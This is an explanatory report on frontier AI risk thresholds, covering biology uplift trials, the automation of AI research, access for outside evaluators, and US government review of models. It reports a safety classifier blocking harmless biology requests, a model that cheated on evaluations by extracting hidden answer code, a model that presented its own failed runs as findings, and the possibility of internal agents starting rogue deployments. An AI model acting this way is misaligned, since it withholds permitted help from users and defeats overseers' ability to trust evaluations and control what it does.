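Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether any of this carries over to practical work. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without a teacher on five tasks that together modelled viral reverse genetics, which means producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

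Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The largest difference on a single task was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. If models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model group's favour about 6% of the time.

Other measures favoured the models slightly. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

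Hong and colleagues ran the trial carefully. They registered their main measure in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design. The main weakness is that so few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

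### How a high score and a small effect fit together

A model can answer a virologist's test question correctly and still be little help to a beginner. The test question already contains the right details in the right technical terms. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter, and may not notice when the model's reply is wrong. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task, so participants who used them submitted their first requests sooner but were no more likely than the other group to request the right materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text.

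Suppose that 60% of novices with only the internet choose the right procedure, and that a model raises this to 90%. In both groups, only 8% of those who choose correctly have the manual skill to finish. Overall success then rises from 4.8% to 7.2%. With 77 people in each group, that is a difference of fewer than two people, too small for a trial of that size to detect reliably. A test of knowledge would show a big improvement and a laboratory trial would probably show none, but both results would be accurate.

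The trial also used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### Would more knowledge mean more attacks?

Those who would restrict models based on test scores argue that a lack of expert advice is one of the main things stopping would-be attackers. In their view, more attackers will succeed if a model supplies that advice, and the harm could be so great that even a small increase in its probability justifies safeguards. OpenAI based its choice of tests on a similar hypothesis that learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting, is one of the main bottlenecks for novices. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion about Astra.

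Expert forecasts give this view some support. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. According to TIME, most participants did not expect AI to surpass humans on the virology test until after 2030, but it already had.

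*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to turn test results into a level of risk. It estimates that if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make a complex pathogen, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. It equates this with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that AI would enable an extra 10% of graduates to make the pathogen. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 participants finished the core tasks, but about 13 would have had to finish for the models to have added ten percentage points.

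The opposing view is that hands-on skill, materials and intent still limit what an attacker can do, whatever information a model provides. The trial supports the point about skill, since more than nine in ten participants failed with or without a model. It probably understates the difficulty of getting materials, because Hong and colleagues supplied them along with a fully equipped laboratory. However, the cell culture result weakens the point about skill, because more than half of the internet group managed the task without a mentor, which specialists had expected to be hard.

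Intent is the hardest of the three limits to measure. Few people want to cause an epidemic, and a chatbot does not obviously change that. As a hypothetical example, if 100 people seriously tried over some period, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 10%. If a model doubled each person's chance, the total would rise to about 18%. Rare intent keeps the risk low, but a model could still nearly double it, so the sceptics have a stronger case that the danger is small than that models add nothing to it.

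In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues checked how well specialists understand these limits. They asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known.

| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with models |
|---|---|---|
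| Forecasters with strong records | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The groups were small, but the virologists' estimates were the furthest off, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Across the two surveys, specialists underestimated how soon AI would beat them on a written test and overestimated how much it would help a novice in the laboratory.

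After seeing the trial results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents still thought such trials mattered, since a future result of 25% success with models and 5% without would have raised their median estimate to 0.7%. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The median of such widely spread estimates is a poor basis for a precise rule, but it is enough to justify taking the risk seriously.

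### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is this thin, the burden of proof can decide whether a developer adds extra safeguards. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model gives novices serious help. Given the same test results, a developer that adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure of the danger will release the model without them, while one that must be 95% sure the model is safe will add them.

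The standard should depend on what each mistake costs. If unnecessary safeguards would cost users $200 million, and a missed capability would cause $10 billion of preventable harm, the safeguards are worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. If the preventable harm were only $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 40%. Because the worst biological harms are so large, Anthropic and OpenAI had a good case for acting in 2025 before they could confirm that their models had the capability.

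Once a developer has put safeguards in place as a precaution, it has less reason to find out whether they are needed. Anthropic writes that in such cases it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

Both companies have concluded that their models fall below the higher threshold, but the evidence is less solid than their ratings make it seem. OpenAI gave Astra four tests that involve predicting the results of biological experiments, and Astra scored below the Critical mark on all of them. OpenAI set those marks provisionally, drawing on internal discussion and outside experts, and admits that three were difficult to set. On the closest test, Astra scored 0.528 against a mark of 0.600, so a slightly lower mark would have changed that result.

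Anthropic relies more on human judgement. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that the case for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 rests mostly on the model's substantial failures in exercises with experts and non-experts. The model rarely had original ideas, gave optimistic plans until someone challenged them, and made errors that only a knowledgeable user would catch. But in another exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease, graders could not reliably tell the plans of general biologists using the model from those of specialists using it. One team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure. CB-2 is about replacing scarce specialists, so this result makes the capability harder to rule out.

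Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it restricted the model's use for some advanced biology even though it judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold. It did the same with Mythos 5.1. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* argues that developers should set official warning levels for this grey area, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. This would be an improvement because outsiders could see what triggered the extra safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some protections before a model reaches its critical levels, and in April 2026 it added a category of "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

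### Biologists who could not use the model

Much of the burden of Anthropic's caution fell on legitimate researchers. Soon after Fable 5 launched, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that it had flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Anthropic had promoted the model for drug discovery, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash when it emerged that the safeguards would pass questions about biological and chemical research to an older model.

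Anthropic replied in August that it had expected the frustration. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. It had since rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts, and in its own tests the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%. The change mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Anthropic still blocks many questions about virology, toxicology and drug design, and it advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

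With the August change, Anthropic removed most of the original block within two months, and it still considers the model safe to offer, which shows that the block was much wider than it needed to be. None of the studies above suggests that explaining a blood test helps anyone make a weapon. The remaining restrictions are easier to defend, because they cover the kind of knowledge on which models now outscore specialists. But they also limit the people most likely to put that knowledge to good use, so Anthropic has started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to several models, including Mythos, with looser biological safeguards.

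## When AI research by AI should trigger limits

Thresholds for cyberattacks and biology concern what people could do with a model. Developers also watch for a model that could do much of the work of building better models. Such a model might become dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. If a model speeds up AI research, its successor arrives sooner and may speed up research further. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Its most extreme form is an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating without human help.

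For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since 182 researchers received invitations and seven of the 25 interviewed had published on related topics.

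### Full automation or faster progress

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) lists the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those that treat automated AI research as an important capability to track. OpenAI also applies its High and Critical levels to self-improvement. The Critical level requires safeguards during development, and these matter most here because a model would be helping to build its successor at that stage.

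In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it completely.

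Full automation of AI research is fairly easy to recognize, but much of the acceleration in AI progress may come before it. A threshold based on the pace of progress would apply earlier, but pace is hard to measure. Naam (2026) writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic says it will soon reach a threshold at which AI doubles its pace of progress.

METR examined Anthropic's pace in October and found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI probably caused more than half of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused exactly half of the increase, then AI alone made progress 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic could therefore have reached a doubling if the threshold counts all acceleration,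 but not if it counts only the part due to AI.

Outsiders can do little to settle this disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

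A simpler threshold would be easier to check but might measure the wrong thing. For example, a regulator could measure how much of a company's code AI writes, but that share could pass 90% without the company's research going much faster. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a researcher from the interview study who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger people fear. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed were split on such red lines, though almost all favoured requiring more transparency.

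### The case for limits

People who want limits argue that AI is speeding up AI research, that safety work and oversight are not keeping pace, and that competition stops any one company from slowing down.

The main doubt is whether the speed-up can last, since research also needs computing power and good judgement about which experiments to run. If a project takes four days of coding and six days of training models, cutting the coding time to zero shortens it from ten days to six, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion, similarly argues that producing more code need not speed up research by the same amount. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that physical work such as making better chips can't be sped up without limit.

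In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power holding it back. He thinks this rules out the strongest versions of the bottleneck objection, but he still finds it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". This seems right, since the evidence that AI is already speeding up research is good but doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself.

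Better judgement could also make up for limited computing power. If a model chose its experiments so well that it needed only half as many, the six days of training in the example would become three. With no time spent on coding, research would then go more than three times as fast as it did originally.

Anthropic has some evidence that models help less with judgement than with coding in safety work. Its benchmark uses 92 pairs of safety research proposals to test how often a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

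The opposing argument is that safety researchers can use the same models to run experiments and monitor other models, so their work should speed up too. The benchmark is weak evidence against this, because choosing between proposals is only a small part of the job. However, some oversight depends on people understanding what the models have done. If staff can properly review 100 experiments a week and AI agents run 200, half go unreviewed. A company could run fewer experiments, but it would lose some of the speed that made automation attractive.

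Competition makes that sacrifice harder. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice, and argues that nobody has a clear framework for predicting the outcome. A simplified, invented example shows why the choice is difficult. Two companies each decide whether to hand over their research to AI. If both wait, each gains 60. If one starts alone and it goes well, it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. If both start and it goes well, each gains 50. If there is a disaster, each company loses 100, whoever started. The table shows what a company can expect on average.

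| Chance of disaster if anyone starts | Both wait | It starts alone | It waits but its rival starts | Both start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 80 | −10 | 35 |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | −30 | 5 |

At a 10% risk, each company does better by starting, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both waited. At a 30% risk, a company would prefer to wait if it were sure its rival would too. An agreement that each side could check might then be enough, even without a penalty for breaking it. Competition is therefore most likely to prevent restraint when companies think the risk is modest or can't see what their rivals are doing.

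OpenAI's two-week training pause and Anthropic's pause on releases show that companies can exercise some restraint despite competition. But a two-week pause sets a company back much less than a long one, and a company that pauses releases can continue its research.

### What the tests found

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If the trend continued for another year, 27 hours would become about 270, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks.

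Estimates for such long tasks are imprecise. In March, Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks at the time and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. It has since added longer tasks.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

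In a small pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and that task had a clear measure of success.

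TasteVal directly tests part of research judgement. A model or a human expert decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, does the programming. This stops a good programmer with poor ideas from getting a high score. The test has eight open-ended AI research tasks, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

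Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as those best attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about ten hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 23. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

Other results from the same study are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions by originality, and none contained a truly new component. But none of the human submissions did either, so tasks of this length may not leave enough time for invention. The best experts were also more careful than Fable 5.1 about chance results. They measured how much scores varied between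 identical runs, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Epoch AI gave models work from its own organization, and staff graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of that standard and Fable 5.2 met 82%. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

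*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example of a lack of judgement from the previous round, in October. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch AI had removed a chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, which partly explains the finding that no model passed any task.

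### Why the results point in different directions

The results depend heavily on how easy it is to check the work. Developers train models by rewarding them for good results, which works best when a computer can score each attempt. Most of METR's tasks and all of TasteVal's have clear scores, whereas a person has to judge whether a research plan is good. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54. This drop is consistent with models doing worse when work is harder to check, but with only four tasks, it could be due to chance.

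The tests also use different standards of success. A time horizon counts tasks that a model completes half the time, while Epoch AI asks for work it could accept without corrections. Suppose a research project has ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It would complete the project without a mistake only 35% of the time, so an employer would not trust it to work alone. But a researcher who checks each step and fixes the one in ten that the model gets wrong could work much faster. AI could therefore double the pace of research at Anthropic while every model failed Epoch AI's tasks.

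Naam thinks internal data from OpenAI and Google show that the popular forecasts are badly wrong. He compared the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time at those companies with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as Google's. This is good evidence against treating a time horizon as the length of time a model can replace an employee. It is weaker evidence about the pace of AI research, since automating many short tasks can still save a lot of time. It is also little evidence about Anthropic, which has not published comparable data.

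The evidence suggests that AI is still some way from meeting a threshold based on replacing researchers, but that at least one company may already have met one based on faster research. Because research speeds up before it is fully automated, waiting for full automation would mean acting late. Jaffe and Sherburn show how uncertain the longer forecasts are. When they put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the probability that better research judgement alone would lead to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, because their tasks are much smaller and tidier than real frontier research.

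### Why limits on release don't fit

Withholding a model from the public keeps attackers from using it, but the company can still use it for research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that rules triggered only by a model's release therefore don't address the risks of automated AI research.

Limiting the release of models could speed up AI research by AI. If a company uses half its chips to serve customers and then withholds its best model, it could use some of those chips to run more AI researchers. Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to keep more of their models with advanced coding or research abilities to themselves. The most common reasons were to avoid helping competitors and to save scarce computing power. Others expected companies to release such models anyway, because they need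 revenue and investment. One of the researchers worried that outsiders would know less about models that stayed inside a company.

Internal use of AI models poses risks beyond speed. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This could happen even if no customer had access to the models.

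Limits would therefore have to cover what the company itself does with the model. They could require the company to monitor its AI agents, protect the model's weights, report how much AI is speeding up its research, and stop expanding automated research if its safety staff could no longer review the work. A draft bill in the US Congress would go further and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra during development shows that some internal controls are practical, though expensive.

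In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Opinion had shifted partly because of several incidents that year in which models acted outside their test environments, and staff at some companies had already issued a public statement in July.

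Employees who have worked with these models know things that outsiders don't. But the sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the article doesn't show what share of the staff agrees with them. Some sources also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Slower releases address the danger from customers, but they alone would not slow OpenAI's research with unreleased models. Anthropic addressed internal use more directly in its reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said that its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. It also said that it "may slow down or hold back" even when this is costly, but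 did not say what result would make it do so.

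## Who should decide that a threshold has been crossed

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI still decided for themselves when to stop. An outside evaluator, a security agency, or a regulator acting under a statute could decide instead. Whoever decides should understand the model, have full access to it, have no stake in the outcome, act before the model does harm, and be accountable for mistakes. No candidate meets all these criteria well, but most have now at least been tried in the role.

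### A developer grading itself

The best argument for letting the developer decide is that it has the most information and gets it first. It holds every version of the model, the training data and the records of how its staff use the model, and it can halt a training run the same day. OpenAI rated Astra Critical three months before the AI Security Institute published evidence that supported the rating. The main objection is that a developer loses money and time if it decides that its model has crossed the threshold.

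Anthropic's August risk report shows how it can matter who decides. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic reported in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it was plausible "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and calculated from one of its indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

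METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, so the data could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the line. The decision therefore required judgment, and Anthropic decided in its own favor. This isn't evidence of bad faith, since Anthropic itself gave METR the figures that exposed the problem.

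In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think that crossing it "should not count", because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to excuse itself. He accepts that companies may loosen their rules on good evidence, but wants them to need much stronger evidence when a decision is pending. A company could make its thresholds easier to honour by saying in advance how it will treat uncertainty. For example, it could count a threshold of 2 as crossed once the top of its estimated range reaches 2.

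### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator has no product to sell and can compare several companies' models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. It points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

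In June, evaluators had much less power than that. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post about the evaluation. METR did not change its conclusions after their review, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

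The same evaluation shows how much judgement even an independent test requires. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, over 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours if it discarded them. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

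In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes the terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the conditions for two of them.

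| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Its findings, without a veto | Redactions in categories set in advance. Anthropic decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
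| METR at OpenAI | Versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own assessment | Redactions of confidential information, and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI | A report that it edits itself | Redactions, and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the models' inner workings | Findings as the work progresses | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

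Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

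In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise, and Goodfire's role looked to him like contract work.

Transluce cannot publish its results about internal-only models, which leaves an important gap because a company's most capable models may be unreleased. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides management will see them. Redactions can also hide a lot, as they did in METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic. METR was allowed to say that evidence was missing, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

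Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

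The point about authority is the most serious. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but Anthropic could remove METR's team, while a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A law that guaranteed these would resolve much of Gyges's objection. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

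Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could test. She therefore thinks it is too early to talk about "verifying" and "auditing". This problem would affect anyone given the job of deciding. It is worse for loss of control than for cyberattacks, because an evaluator can watch a model break into a network.

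### The order of June 2

Under the order that the White House issued on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified testing process and set the threshold. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that was dangerous only in biology.

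Developers take part voluntarily. A developer can ask whether a model it is building meets the definition, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The public may not get the model until well after that. The order creates no licensing power, so officials who found something alarming during the 30 days could ask the developer to delay release, but they would need some other legal power to require a delay.

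The length of the review was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft in May allowed 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The final text also requires the three agencies to consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The order doesn't mention that institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But CAISI already had voluntary agreements with developers to test their models before release, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expects that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's work.

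CISA's role is more about defence than about deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold. Under the order, CISA must help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also helps set up a clearinghouse where the government and companies can check newly found vulnerabilities and decide which to patch first.

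The strongest argument for letting a security agency decide is that it knows what attackers are trying to do and what they can already do without the model. It can also keep its test questions secret, so developers can't train on them, even by accident. The main objection is that outsiders can't check its reasoning. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction, but that giving the NSA's director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It both protects American systems and gathers foreign intelligence, so its spies may want to use a flaw that defenders want to repair.

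### GPT-5.6 as a trial run

The US government reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before the new process was ready. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, had asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

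The next day, around 20 companies received the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had been showing it to the government for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. In its own announcement, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which leaves open whether officials could have rejected any of them.

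CAISI then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported when the government lifted the limits. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the general release date as July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

Thirteen days is quick for a government review, and a short delay for OpenAI compared with a long licensing process. But little of the process followed the order's text. The order gives only a consulting role to the White House offices that made the request, and it assigns no role by name to CAISI, which did the testing. OpenAI objected that companies and the government were working without the concrete standards the order had called for, so it could not know in advance what result would clear the model. The request was also less voluntary than it looked, because less than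 two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used an export-control order to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models.

### What the law requires

None of the main laws in force or about to take effect automatically blocks the release of a model that has a specified capability. The EU comes closest, because the European Commission can restrict a model's availability case by case. But no specified capability level obliges it to do so, and a model classed as having "systemic risk" may still go on sale if its developer meets extra duties.

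American states rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's similar law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

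Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, which leaves little more than a year to develop the methods that Cotra finds missing. An annual audit is also a slow way to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, since a developer may release several models between audits. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, the company still chooses the threshold.

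All these laws make it easier to find out that a developer ignored its own threshold, and some make ignoring it expensive. But in the three states, the developer still writes the threshold and is the first to judge whether a model has crossed it.

### Three bills in Congress

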